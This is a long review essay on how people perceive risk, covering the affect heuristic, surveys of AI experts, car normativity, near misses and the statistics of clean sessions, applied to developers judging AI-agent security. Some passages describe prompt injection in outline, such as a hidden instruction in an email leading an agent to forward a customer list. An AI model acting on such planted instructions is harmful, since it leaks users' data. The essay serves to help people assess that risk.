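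People might also be giving the net ratings that Gregory and Mendelsohn described. Finucane and colleagues argue that their text experiment is evidence against a deliberate explanation, because someone reasoning carefully would see that information about benefits is irrelevant to risk. But this is true only of someone who rates risk separately from benefit. Someone who gives net ratings would lower the risk rating after reading that the benefits are large, as the affect heuristic also predicts. They should also raise it after reading that the benefits are small, but people in the replication did not. If that finding is sound, it counts against both the net-rating explanation and the simple version of the affect heuristic.

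Evidence about people's moods doesn't settle where the inverse relation comes from either, because the relation seems to be stronger in both good and bad moods. In the American half of the replication sample, it was slightly stronger among people who reported being in a better mood. Efendić and colleagues think that people in a good mood may rely more on shortcuts. But earlier researchers found that putting people in a bad mood also strengthened the relation.

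Activities that people rate as riskier tend to be rated as less beneficial, even when different people rate the risks and the benefits. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested this with 575 young Swedish adults and a list of 64 activities. Some people rated only the risks, some only the benefits, and some both. The correlation between the average risk and benefit ratings was −0.85 for the people who rated both, and −0.86 when the two sets of ratings came from separate groups. The pattern therefore does not depend on people seeing both scales and feeling that they ought to give contrasting answers.

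Skagerlund and colleagues take this as a sign that the affect heuristic is robust, but their list of activities ranged from smoking, shoplifting and taking cocaine to drinking water, taking a walk and reading a book. Even people who judged every item perfectly would surely show a strong inverse relation on that list. Fox-Glassman and Weber also used separate groups, with a different list, and found no systematic relation. The choice of items probably explains much of the difference.

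In a smaller study, Skagerlund and colleagues tested whether some people are less prone to the inverse relation than others. They gave 41 students at Linköping University a set of mental tests, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost ten cents, but it costs five. Students who did better on the puzzles tended to have a weaker inverse relation, with a correlation of 0.32 after controlling for general intelligence.

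The study can't support the conclusion that engineers, who are presumably good at such puzzles, are fairly safe from the affect heuristic. With only 41 students, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about 0.57. It was also one of several relationships the researchers examined, and they advise caution themselves. Nor is a weaker inverse relation necessarily more accurate, because risk and benefit may really be inversely related across a list that runs from cocaine to drinking water.

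The most developed alternative to the affect heuristic is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012) compared the two in *How Do People Judge Risks*, using students in Basel and lists of causes of death. They asked the students how many people they knew personally who had died of each cause, and how much dread each cause evoked. They then checked which answer better predicted the students' choices between pairs of causes.

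When students chose which of two causes from a mixed set kills more people, memory predicted their choices better than dread did, with 81.5 percent correct compared with 76.7 percent. When other students chose which cause posed the higher risk of dying, memory predicted 78.9 percent correctly and dread 76.6 percent, a difference too small to show which predicts better. These figures cover only about a fifth of the pairs, those for which both memory and dread gave a prediction. Often the students knew nobody who had died of either cause.

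Feelings seem to affect answers more when the question is vague, such as "How risky is this?", than when it is specific, such as "How many people does this kill each year?" The experiments with benefit texts all used vague questions. A text about how much time an agent saves might change a developer's 1-to-10 risk rating more than their estimate of how many injection attacks in a hundred will succeed.

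Pachur and colleagues only measured memories and feelings, but Efendić, the first author of the replication, tried to change both. *How do People Judge Risk?* (Efendić, 2021) describes an experiment in which 143 Americans were asked to list either two or eight people they knew who had died of a particular cause. Sometimes they also saw an unpleasant picture, such as a car crash or a cancerous stomach. Those asked for eight people gave higher estimates of the number of deaths, with a median of 30,000 a year, compared with 25,000 for those asked for two. The pictures had no detectable effect on the estimates.

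This apparent advantage for memory came from an uneven comparison. The pictures barely changed how people felt, lowering their average rating from about 18.5 to 17.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. People already feel bad about stomach cancer. In 63 percent of cases, participants could not think of anybody who had died of the cause in question, so the request for eight names may have worked partly as a hint that such deaths are common. Efendić also found weak statistical evidence that remembering more deaths made people feel worse, which in turn raised their estimates. In other research, which Efendić and colleagues mention in the replication, photographs of flooded houses did raise perceived risk, but they could have done so by upsetting people or by giving them an example to remember.

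None of this memory research included benefits, so it doesn't directly explain why a text about cheap electricity makes a power station seem safer. Reading about the advantages might make fewer dangers come to mind. Finucane and colleagues accept that the two heuristics may overlap, since the examples people remember often evoke feelings.

The distinction matters for agents because the two explanations predict different effects of experience. On the availability account, a developer who has never seen a successful prompt injection will think the risk is low, even if the agent is a nuisance to use, because they have no examples to recall. Seeing one attack succeed should change their mind. On the affect account, a developer who dislikes the agent should already be worried, and one who loves it may rate the risk as fairly low even if they can recall an attack.

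The closest experiment on AI measured support for adopting it rather than perceived risk. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* describes a study in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI. The researchers varied the stated odds that its workers would be better off on balance, and as the odds got worse, women's support for the adoption fell more steeply than men's. But people can withdraw support because the benefits have shrunk, without thinking the technology is more dangerous. The scenario could not separate smaller benefits from greater harm, because the odds were for a net effect, which combines the two.

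## Surveys of experts, including AI researchers

Experts usually see less risk in a new technology than the public does but, like the public, they often rate its risk lower when they rate its benefit higher. Expertise seems to help most with hazards that science understands well, which do not yet include AI agents. The surveys of AI experts reached mostly academics and conference speakers, and few of the people who decide what an agent is allowed to do.

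### Known hazards and new ones

Knowledge might protect people from the affect heuristic, because someone who can work out how dangerous a thing is has less need to rely on a feeling about it. Sokolowska and Sleboda examined this in four studies, with hazards ranging from investments to stem cell research. They distinguished a person's own knowledge of a hazard from what scientists know about it. Technical expertise helped people avoid oversimplified judgments when scientists understood the consequences well. For new and poorly understood hazards, such as stem cell research, experts too showed the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

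Agents fall in between. Researchers have measured how often attackers can hijack particular models, so a developer who knows that work can estimate the chance that a hidden instruction will succeed. But nobody has decades of loss records from companies that gave agents access to their mailboxes. Expertise may therefore help a developer more in estimating that chance than in estimating the expected yearly loss, for which the developer has little to go on besides a feeling about the agent. Experts who judge risk and benefit separately can still be wrong about both.

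Yoav Ganzach's *Judging Risk and Return of Financial Assets* (2000) found a similar pattern in finance. Investments make a good test because higher returns usually come with higher risk, so judging high-return assets to be safer is hard to defend. When financial analysts judged unfamiliar assets, they rated those with higher expected returns as less risky, apparently because they based both judgments on their overall attitude to the asset. With familiar assets, their judgments of risk and return rose together. Analysts evidently needed knowledge of the particular asset, as well as general expertise, to avoid the error.

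A skilled programmer who has just installed an unfamiliar email connector is in much the same position as an analyst looking at an unfamiliar share. But familiarity may help the programmer less than the analyst, because a share has a public price record that shows how risky it has been, while an agent that leaked a customer list last month may look exactly like one that didn't.

*The inverse relation between risks and benefits* (Sleboda and Lagerkvist, 2021) describes other research on expertise as inconclusive. Some studies found that experts and laypeople differed over the risks of activities such as nuclear power, surgery and mountain climbing. Others found no difference, including a study of loss-prevention managers in the British oil and gas industry, who resemble people who approve AI deployments more closely than academics do. However, experts and the public can reach the same risk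 judgment in different ways, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether perceived benefit influenced either group.

### People who enjoy thinking

Sleboda and Lagerkvist's own survey examined how people think rather than what they know. They asked 3,228 Swedish residents to rate the harms and benefits of pesticides, food additives, vaccinations and two uses of gene technology on scales from 1 to 11. Participants also completed the 30-statement Need for Cognition scale, which measures how much a person enjoys thinking. The researchers expected the inverse relation between perceived harm and benefit to be weaker among people who enjoy thinking.

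They found the opposite. Among the 635 people with the highest scores, the correlation between harm and benefit to humans ranged from −0.39 for pesticides to −0.60 for vaccinations. Among the 500 with the lowest scores, it was positive for all five technologies, ranging from 0.34 to 0.44.

Careless answers could explain those positive correlations. It would be strange if disliking thought made people better at telling risk from benefit. On 18 of the 30 statements, agreeing lowers the score, so someone who gave every statement a 4 out of 5 without reading it would score 84. That would put them in the low group, whose members scored below about 88. Such people might also give every harm and benefit the same rating, with one choosing 8 throughout and another 6, and enough of them would produce a positive correlation. Consistent with this, the low group's average ratings for all five technologies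 lay between 6.4 and 7.5, just above the middle of the scale.

The high scorers' result is harder to dismiss because they were presumably paying attention. Those who saw more benefit in a technology still saw less harm. This isn't necessarily a mistake. On average they rated vaccinations 8.7 for benefit to humans and 4.4 for harm, which is surely closer to the truth than the low scorers' 7.4 and 6.8. Some high scorers may have known more about vaccines than others. They also gave quite different ratings for harm and benefit when their attitude to a technology was neutral, which the affect heuristic doesn't predict.

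This seems to conflict with the small study by Skagerlund and colleagues, in which students who did well on trick puzzles had a somewhat weaker inverse relation. But enjoying thinking is different from being good at puzzles, and the two studies also measured different correlations. Skagerlund and colleagues correlated each student's ratings across many activities, whereas Sleboda and Lagerkvist correlated many people's ratings of one technology.

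Skill at reasoning may even increase bias when people care about the answer. Sleboda and Lagerkvist cite an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who asked people to interpret the results of an invented study. When the results were about a skin treatment, people who were better with numbers interpreted them more accurately. When the same numbers were about a gun ban, the more numerate people were more divided along political lines. A clever developer who is attached to an agent might likewise be good at finding reasons why an attack would fail. But gun control is tied to political identity more than most software is, so the effect may be much weaker for agents.

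### Trust among nanotechnology experts

Experts may rate a technology as less risky because they trust the people in charge of it. In *Laypeople's and Experts' Perception of Nanotechnology Hazards*, Siegrist, Keller and colleagues (2007) surveyed 46 experts and 375 laypeople about 20 uses of nanotechnology (engineering materials at the scale of a few billionths of a metre) and three other hazards. Both groups thought asbestos was much riskier than any of the nanotechnology uses. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each application, dread and trust in government appeared to be important for how risky people thought it was.

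Michael Siegrist told Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, that the experts saw significantly less risk than the laypeople and had more trust in government agencies to protect people's health. He also said that many companies had no structured way of assessing the risks of their nanoparticles. If so, it isn't clear why the experts were confident. They may have known more about the materials than the public did, or they may have assumed that somebody else had checked. A developer of AI agents may likewise assume that the model vendor has dealt with prompt injection, while the vendor expects the developer to restrict the agent's permissions.

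Experts sometimes worry more than the public, as Nanowerk reported in *Some nanotechnology risks worry scientists more than the public* (2007). Scientists can see dangers that laypeople have not thought about, and their greater worry about some risks suggests that they are not just enthusiasts who play down every risk.

### Academics who study AI

The most detailed comparison for AI is a survey by Brauner and colleagues, which asked 119 academics with some expertise in AI and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 imagined AI futures. Each person rated a random 15 scenarios, such as AI that drives cars, writes news or destroys humanity. They rated how likely each was within ten years, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative overall. The peer-reviewed version, *Charting the AI perception gap*, appeared in April 2026,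 but the figures here are from the August 2025 preprint.

| Average rating, from −100 to +100 | AI academics | German public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25 | 13 |
| Personal risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall verdict | −4 | −20 |

The academics saw less risk and more benefit than the public, though their overall verdict was still slightly negative. Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how much risk and benefit each affected a person's overall verdict. For the academics, 10 extra points of benefit raised the verdict by 6.2 points, and 10 extra points of risk lowered it by 2.0. For the public, the figures were 7.0 and 3.6. The academics therefore gave benefit about three times as much weight as risk, and the public about twice as much.

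Giving risk less weight is different from underestimating it. In the earlier formula for risk taking, *b* is the weight, or how much someone minds risk, and *c* is the distortion, or how far perceived benefit lowers perceived risk. The correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit is more relevant to *c*, and it was weaker among the academics, at −0.30 (95 percent interval −0.45 to −0.12), than among the public, at −0.64 (−0.67 to −0.60). The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

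With these two results, the formula suggests that the academics were less prone to double counting than the public. The weights make *b* about 0.3 for the academics and 0.5 for the public. If the entire correlation came from perceived benefit lowering perceived risk, which is almost certainly too strong an assumption, *c* would be roughly 0.3 for the academics and 0.6 for the public. Each extra point of benefit would then count as about 1.1 points for an academic and 1.3 for a member of the public.

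Both apparent differences depend on comparing people with one another. When scenarios are compared instead, the gap between the two correlations disappears and the difference in weights shrinks, with benefit weighted about 1.6 times as heavily as risk by the academics and 1.4 times by the public. So the claim that AI experts care three times as much about benefit as about risk describes how the academics differed from each other, and does not hold for their preferences among scenarios.

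Even the weaker correlation across individuals might not mean that the academics judge risk and benefit more separately than the public does. Academics who have chosen to work on AI may have more similar feelings about it than the public, which includes people who love AI and people who hate it. Suppose that how much people like AI influences their ratings of risk and benefit to the same degree in both groups, so that expertise gives no protection. If the academics' liking varied half as much as the public's, a correlation of −0.64 in the public would become about −0.31 among the academics, which is almost exactly what Brauner and colleagues found.

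The academics may also have rated the risks lower because they knew more about AI, or they may have gone into the field because they already thought it useful and safe. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which computer science students trusted AI more and saw less risk in it than the general public did, and another in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see more risk. Another possible explanation is that the question asked about personal risk, and someone whose career depends on AI may really have less to lose from it than a truck driver. The low rating would then be accurate, but it would be no use for judging what an agent might do to other people's data.

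### Where the academics were more worried

The academics saw more benefit than the public did in 58 of the 71 scenarios, and in 47 of those they also saw less risk. We would expect this if a more favourable view of AI affected both ratings. But they also saw less risk in seven of the 13 scenarios where they saw less benefit. For example, they thought it even less useful than the public did for AI to make society lazy or regard humans as a threat, yet they were also less worried about these outcomes. They considered most of these seven scenarios less likely than the public did, which may have affected how risky they seemed.

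The remaining 11 scenarios don't fit the inverse relation either, since the academics saw both more benefit and more risk. They included AI that knows everything about a person, AI that can recreate itself, and AI that determines warfare. The academics' answers are consistent with recognizing that a more capable system can do both more good and more harm. But only about 25 academics rated each scenario, so an average could easily be 20 points off, and the counts of scenarios are more informative than any single comparison.

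Some differences between the academics and the public are large enough to take seriously. The academics saw much less personal risk in AI that flies airplanes autonomously (−13, compared with the public's 37) and more in AI that favours certain groups of people (62, compared with 38).

The scenario closest to an AI agent is one in which AI "supports me as a helper in my tasks". Of all 71 scenarios, the academics rated it highest for benefit, at 76, and third-lowest for risk, at −35. They rated the misuse of AI by criminals highest for risk, at 78. These two scenarios can describe the same agent, since a criminal could hijack somebody's helper through its inbox. The academics may well have known this, but nothing in the helper scenario would have reminded them. It did not mention an inbox, stored passwords or any other access, and a low risk rating is reasonable for a helper that has none.

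The typical academic finished the survey, which included 75 ratings, in nine and a half minutes, so each rating took less than eight seconds on average. Brauner and colleagues accept that such quick answers capture people's feelings more than their considered opinions. The survey is therefore good evidence of first impressions, but weaker evidence of what the same academics would conclude if they had a week to review an agent's permissions.

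More than half of the 119 people in Brauner and colleagues' final sample described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed, not as experts. Respondents had a median of five years of experience and five publications, and most worked in Germany. Brauner and colleagues had contacted about 450 researchers through their own networks, publications and conferences, and asked them to pass the invitation on. People who agree to fill in a survey on the future of AI may feel more strongly about it than those who don't.

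Above all, there is no measured risk to compare the answers with, because nobody knows how much risk a given German professor would face if AI ran companies or controlled food production. If the academics rate the risk of a scenario at 19 and the public rates it at 35, the academics might be underestimating it, the public might be overestimating it, or both might be underestimating it.

### Enthusiasm alongside specific worries

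A much larger American survey found that AI experts can be very enthusiastic about AI in general and still worry about particular dangers. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew Research Center surveys of 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 adults in the United States in 2024. The experts were authors or presenters at one of 21 AI conferences, which covered business and policy as well as research.

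| Share who gave each answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

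The experts were less worried than the public about jobs and human connection, but no less worried about bias or inaccurate information. Impersonation and the misuse of data, which are closer to the security of agents, were also common worries in both groups. If people derived every judgment about AI from one overall feeling, the experts should have been less worried about everything on the list. The pattern fits Sokolowska and Sleboda's finding that feelings guide general judgments more than specific ones. Experts may also have seen more inaccurate output than most people and based their opinion on that.

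However, concern is not quite the same as perceived risk, because a person can be very concerned about something unlikely, or unconcerned about something likely to happen to other people. The published comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show whether the experts who expected the most benefit worried least. The experts who worried about bias and those who expected to benefit could be largely different people.

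The survey comes closest to comparing people who study AI with people who sell it in a question about trust. Among experts at universities, 60 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So did 39 percent of those at private companies, a large share for people judging their own sector. Company employees may be more confident because they know about safeguards that outsiders don't, or because they find it uncomfortable to think badly of their employer. People who distrust AI companies may also avoid working for them. Perceived benefit could contribute to any of these, but the survey can't isolate its effect.

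The answers depend heavily on who is surveyed as an expert. Among the experts in the Pew survey, 63 percent of men thought that AI would have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 percent of women, so a sample with more women would have looked less optimistic. McClain and colleagues did not weight the expert answers because no reliable figures exist on the makeup of the whole population of AI experts, so the results describe only those who responded.

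*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a newer survey, which recruited people for their knowledge of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. Almost all of the 272 participants had worked on AI risk for at least two years. People who choose that work probably started out more worried than the average conference speaker, and people who choose to build AI probably started out more hopeful. A survey of either group could therefore find that experts are more or less worried than the public without showing how expertise affects judgment. The study also ranked risks against each other, so it can't test whether perceived benefit lowers perceived risk.

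Only nine participants worked at a frontier AI company, about 4 percent of those whose employer is known. Another 30 worked at other companies, and 102 were at universities. The people who configure agents for a bank or a hospital could easily be missing from all of these samples, since they have little reason to publish papers, speak at AI conferences or specialise in AI risk. They might judge an agent's risk better than the academics, because they know exactly what it can access. But they also get the credit when it saves time, and many use it every day.

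## Experiments on hazards people have grown used to

People often stop worrying about a danger once they have lived with it for a while unharmed. Someone who runs an AI agent every day could therefore come to think it safe through familiarity alone, even if they see little benefit in it. The best evidence comes from experiments on near misses, in which people who heard about a lucky escape took bigger risks afterwards. Experiments on attitudes to cars are harder to interpret, because cars are useful as well as familiar. Neither kind of experiment tested judgments about AI agents.

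### Car fumes and cigarette smoke

In October 2016 the polling company YouGov asked 1,053 adults in the United Kingdom how far they agreed with five statements about driving. Another 1,104 got the same statements with a word or two changed to make them about smoking, drinking, work or something else. The versions were assigned at random. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023) report the results in *Motonormativity*, a term they use for people's tendency to judge driving more leniently than other things. Goddard (2024), in *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity*, repeated the experiment with 403 Americans and slightly different wording.

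| Statement | UK, driving | UK, other | US, driving | US, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People shouldn't drive/smoke in crowded areas where others breathe the fumes | 17% | 75% | 20% | 94% |
| Risk is a natural part of driving/working, and people must accept that they could be seriously injured | 61% | 31% | 75% | 34% |
| There is no point expecting people to drive/drink less, so society must accept the consequences | about 42% | about 27% | 28% | 15% |
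| It's okay for a delivery driver/chef to bend a few rules for the business | similar | similar | 9% | 6% |
| The police should act if someone leaves a car/belongings in the street and a thief takes them | 87% | 37% | 95% | 53% |

The last row reverses the original statement, counting people who disagreed that the theft was the owner's own fault and no business of the police. The two approximate figures were back-calculated from the published gender breakdown and test statistics.

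The change of wording must have caused the differences, but driving differs from smoking in more than familiarity. A rule against smoking in a crowded street would only make smokers take a short walk, while a rule against driving there would stop deliveries and keep some people from getting to work. Someone who disliked both kinds of fumes equally could still want only the first rule, because they were weighing risk against benefit. Nobody asked the participants how beneficial they thought each activity was.

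Critics noticed this as soon as the study came out. Streetsblog's *The Dangers of Driving Are Way More Normalized Than We Think* (2023) quotes the activist Doug Gordon as saying that "no one drives a cigarette to the grocery store". Ian Walker replied that a lot of driving does society no good, and that in a well-planned town nobody would need a car to buy groceries. He may be right, but survey respondents live in towns as they are now. In an interview for Streetsblog's *Where Does Motonormativity Come From and Which Country Has It Worst* (2025), the researchers said they would expect people to apply the same norms to both versions "if everything else is equal", but the two versions are not otherwise equal.

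The other pairs have similar problems. A car costs thousands of pounds, won't fit indoors and is meant to be left in the street, whereas the belongings might be a laptop on a garden wall. Employers control many of the dangers at work and have a duty to reduce them, so employees have good reason not to accept the chance of serious injury as part of the job.

In the rule-bending pair, the driver and the chef were both helping a business, so the reward was the same in both versions. The British answers did not detectably differ, as we would expect if differences in benefit explain the other gaps. Walker and colleagues suggest instead that people excuse the kind of driving they do themselves, and see a delivery driver as somebody else. We can't tell from this pair which explanation is right. Few people excused either the driver or the chef, so there was little room for a double standard to appear.

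Walker and colleagues also compared drivers with non-drivers. Swansea University's *The blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (2023), the press release for the study, argues that self-interest can't fully explain the answers because non-drivers gave much the same ones as drivers. That is true of most of the statements, but on the one about fumes, 31 percent of non-drivers and only 18 percent of drivers agreed that people shouldn't drive in crowded areas. (Both figures are higher than the overall 17 percent, presumably because they leave out people who neither agreed nor disagreed.) People with less use for a car objected more often, as they would if they were weighing harms against benefits. Non-drivers also benefit from driving, through parcel deliveries and lifts from friends, so they didn't necessarily pick up their leniency towards cars from drivers.

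Another reason not to read too much into the size of the gaps is that Walker and colleagues picked statements they thought had a good chance of showing a difference. They deny that this made the test unfair, since a bias has to exist before anyone can reveal it. That seems a fair defence of the claim that large gaps exist, but five hand-picked pairs can't show how common such gaps are.

The pair about injury is relevant to AI agents even if the double standard is a reasonable trade-off. Most participants acknowledged that driving is dangerous by agreeing that a driver has to accept the chance of serious injury. Driving may therefore be a normalised hazard, a danger so familiar that people stop applying to it the standards they apply to other dangers. A developer could have the same attitude to agents, rating the risk of prompt injection as 7 out of 10 but granting every permission anyway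 because that is how everyone runs them. Asking the developer to rate the risk would not reveal this attitude.

### People who value cars

In *Why do cars get a free ride?*, Walker and te Brömmelstroet (2025) tried to find out where the double standard comes from by surveying 2,035 people in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States. This time everyone rated both versions of each statement on a seven-point scale, in random order and without being able to go back. Each person's score for each of the five pairs was the difference between the two ratings.

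The gap for fumes was again large, averaging 2.15 points. The other four pairs, three of them new, showed much smaller gaps, and two of these went against the supposed bias. People were less inclined to say that nothing could be done about traffic deaths than about deaths from disease. They were also less willing to make non-drivers subsidise drivers than to make non-cyclists subsidise cyclists. The five scores were only weakly related to each other. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a set of questions are related, was 0.28, and researchers usually hope for at least 0.7. It is therefore doubtful that people have one general double standard about cars.

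Walker and te Brömmelstroet nevertheless used a statistical model to extract what the five scores had in common, then looked for what predicted it. The strongest predictor was how much more important a person thought it was to be able to travel by car than without one. This is the closest these studies come to measuring perceived benefit, and the result suggests that benefit is involved in the double standard after all. The survey can't show whether people were making a trade-off or letting their liking for cars distort their judgment.

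How people travelled did not help to predict the double standard, which is some evidence against the idea that it comes from a personal habit of driving. Other people seemed to matter more. The double standard was stronger among those who believed that their friends and family favoured car travel, and weaker in the Netherlands than in the other two countries. How easy it was to drive on the local streets made no difference. People who thought their government favoured cars showed less of a double standard, which surprised the researchers.

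The model accounted for half of the variation in the double standard, but only in the small part that the five scores share. Most of the variation in people's answers lies outside it. The questions were also poor, though Walker and te Brömmelstroet argue that better ones would only have made the findings clearer. The findings are correlations from a single survey, and people may assume that their friends agree with them. In that case, their own views would produce the apparent influence of their friends.

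If the social explanation is right, a developer could get used to a hazard without experiencing it. Someone who joins a team where everyone lets agents run commands without approval might accept the practice as normal on their first day. Counting that person's own sessions with the agent would then miss most of the effect.

### Lucky escapes

The near-miss experiments come closer to isolating the effect of experience, because the researchers varied only what people learned about past events. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not. In the first study in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success,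 and clearly differently after a failure.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. In one experiment, participants saw data on past failures, and one group also got a paragraph about near misses. Across this second set of studies, people with the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often because the risk felt lower to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people calculate a probability by following rules but get their sense of danger from associations, and that a near miss changes only the associations.

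This complicates the advice to ask people for specific estimates instead of vague ratings. A developer who has had a few lucky escapes might correctly put the chance of a successful attack at 1 in 1,000 and still configure the agent as if the chance were zero.

Professional expertise doesn't seem to prevent the effect. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied how people respond to a flood or hurricane threat after escaping harm from an earlier one. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both members of the public and professional risk experts chose less insurance and were less willing to evacuate. A technologist who reviews agent security professionally might therefore be as likely as anyone else to become less cautious after a run of luck, though a hurricane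 scenario is very different from a permissions review.

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in scenarios about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different amounts of expertise. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the reassuring kind "resilient" near misses and the alarming kind "vulnerable" ones.

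Suppose a hidden instruction gets an agent to forward a customer list, and the email bounces because the attacker mistyped the address. The incident report could read "No data left the company" or "A typing error saved the customer list". Both are true, but a manager would probably leave the agent's permissions alone after reading the first, and might remove its access to email that afternoon after reading the second. The trials of training address whether people can learn to notice the second reading.

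In a later experiment, *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about a hurricane threat. Those who heard that an earlier storm had missed without any bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing about the past or heard about a near miss with an obvious bad consequence. Their general willingness to take risks had not changed, but they had become more optimistic, which helped to explain their choices. In the earlier formula for risk taking, *b*, how much a person minds risk, seems to have stayed the same while perceived risk fell.

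Evidence from real disasters is less consistent. Dillon cites a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of evacuation in 1996, after Hurricane Bertha had missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead. The study found no evidence that this false alarm made people ignore warnings about Hurricane Fran later that year. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* describes a survey of people whose homes had narrowly escaped a fire. They perceived less risk afterwards, yet intended to take more precautions. Both responses could be sensible, since a fire burns up fuel that the next one would need, and also reminds people to clear the brush around the house. A drop in perceived risk therefore doesn't necessarily make people less careful, although the survey measured intentions, which people may not carry out.

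### Five hundred clean sessions

Most of the time, the agent does its job and the developer doesn't see even a near miss. How much should that reassure anyone?

Suppose that attackers take control of an agent in one session out of every 1,000, and that what happens in one session doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through 500 sessions without a compromise is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

So the developer will probably never see the problem. In a company with 100 such developers, about 61 would have had no compromises and could honestly tell their colleagues so, even though the company would have had about 50 in total.

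We can also calculate which rates a clean record rules out. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 500 clean sessions is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.006. A developer with 500 clean sessions can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.6 percent, which is six times the rate in the example. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean sessions, or more than a year of working days at ten sessions a day.

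Even this limit of 0.6 percent is optimistic, because it treats every session as a test. An agent that reads only the developer's own files sees no instructions from strangers. If one session in ten includes an outside email or web page, the developer has 50 relevant sessions, and the limit for those is about 5.8 percent. Most of those 50 contained no attack either. The 720 failed attempts against Claude Code's auto mode were all real attacks, so they are far better evidence than 720 ordinary sessions. A developer may also fail to notice a compromise, because data thieves usually leave the original in place. If developers notice only half of all compromises, the limit of 0.6 percent becomes 1.2 percent. Attackers may also ignore an agent until it holds something worth stealing, in which case last year's record is weak evidence about next year's risk.

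Someone who becomes less worried after 500 clean sessions isn't necessarily making a mistake, because a clean record is still evidence. How much less worried they should be depends on which rates of compromise they considered possible. If a developer thinks it equally likely that the agent is compromised once in 100 sessions or once in 10,000, then after 500 clean sessions they can be over 99 percent sure that the lower rate is right. But if the possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the same record lowers the probability of the higher one only from 50 percent to 39 percent.

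Suppose one of the 500 sessions was a near miss, in which an attacker took control but the stolen list bounced. A single compromise in 500 sessions is about six times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, so the developer's probability for the higher rate should rise from 50 percent to 86 percent. If the developer mistakenly counts the near miss as a success, that probability will fall to 39 percent instead.

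Psychologists study this kind of learning in experiments on "decisions from experience", where people learn about a gamble by trying it many times instead of reading the odds. They generally choose as though rare outcomes were less likely than they are, whereas people who read the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. A developer who reads that a certain attack works once in 1,000 attempts may therefore be more cautious than one who has run the agent 500 times, even though the true rate is the same.

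Chance explains some of this. If the rate of compromise is 1 in 1,000 sessions, about 61 percent of developers will see none in 500 sessions and may conclude that the rate is close to zero. About 30 percent will see exactly one, which suggests a rate of 1 in 500, twice the true figure. The remaining 9 percent will see more than one and overestimate the rate even further. The average estimate is correct, but most estimates are too low. People also seem to give extra weight to recent outcomes, so developers may largely discount a compromise last spring if they have had a hundred clean sessions since. Developers can make these errors whether or not they like the agent.

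The experiments mostly involve small sums of money and gambles with fixed odds. Developers face attackers who change their methods, and they can read about other people's incidents as well as learn from their own experience. Both differences affect how far the finding applies to developers, but anyone who relied on their own record would face the same sampling problem.

### From Challenger to AI agents

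Organisations can make the same error as individuals. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights, which had all returned safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and its contractor had gradually come to accept this damage, reclassifying each new problem as a tolerable risk because the last one had caused no disaster. She called this the normalisation of deviance. On her account, most of the people involved thought they were following proper procedure, rather than knowingly breaking rules to meet a deadline.

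In a December 2025 essay, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. He argues that language models don't follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies increasingly let model output trigger actions with serious consequences. Because this usually goes well, companies become less careful or stop having people check, reasoning that "it worked last time", and come to mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. Willison, who recommends the essay and quotes this argument, had been worrying about whether anybody would care about prompt injection before it caused a spectacular loss.

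The clean-session arithmetic supports Rehberger's logic. Showing that an agent is secure takes a very long run of uneventful use, and companies that relax their controls after a few good months haven't had a long enough run. But he argues by analogy, and the quoted passages contain no measurements of how anyone's judgment of the risk has changed. Walker and colleagues also describe society's acceptance of cars as a case of normalisation of deviance, without evidence that standards slipped step by step.

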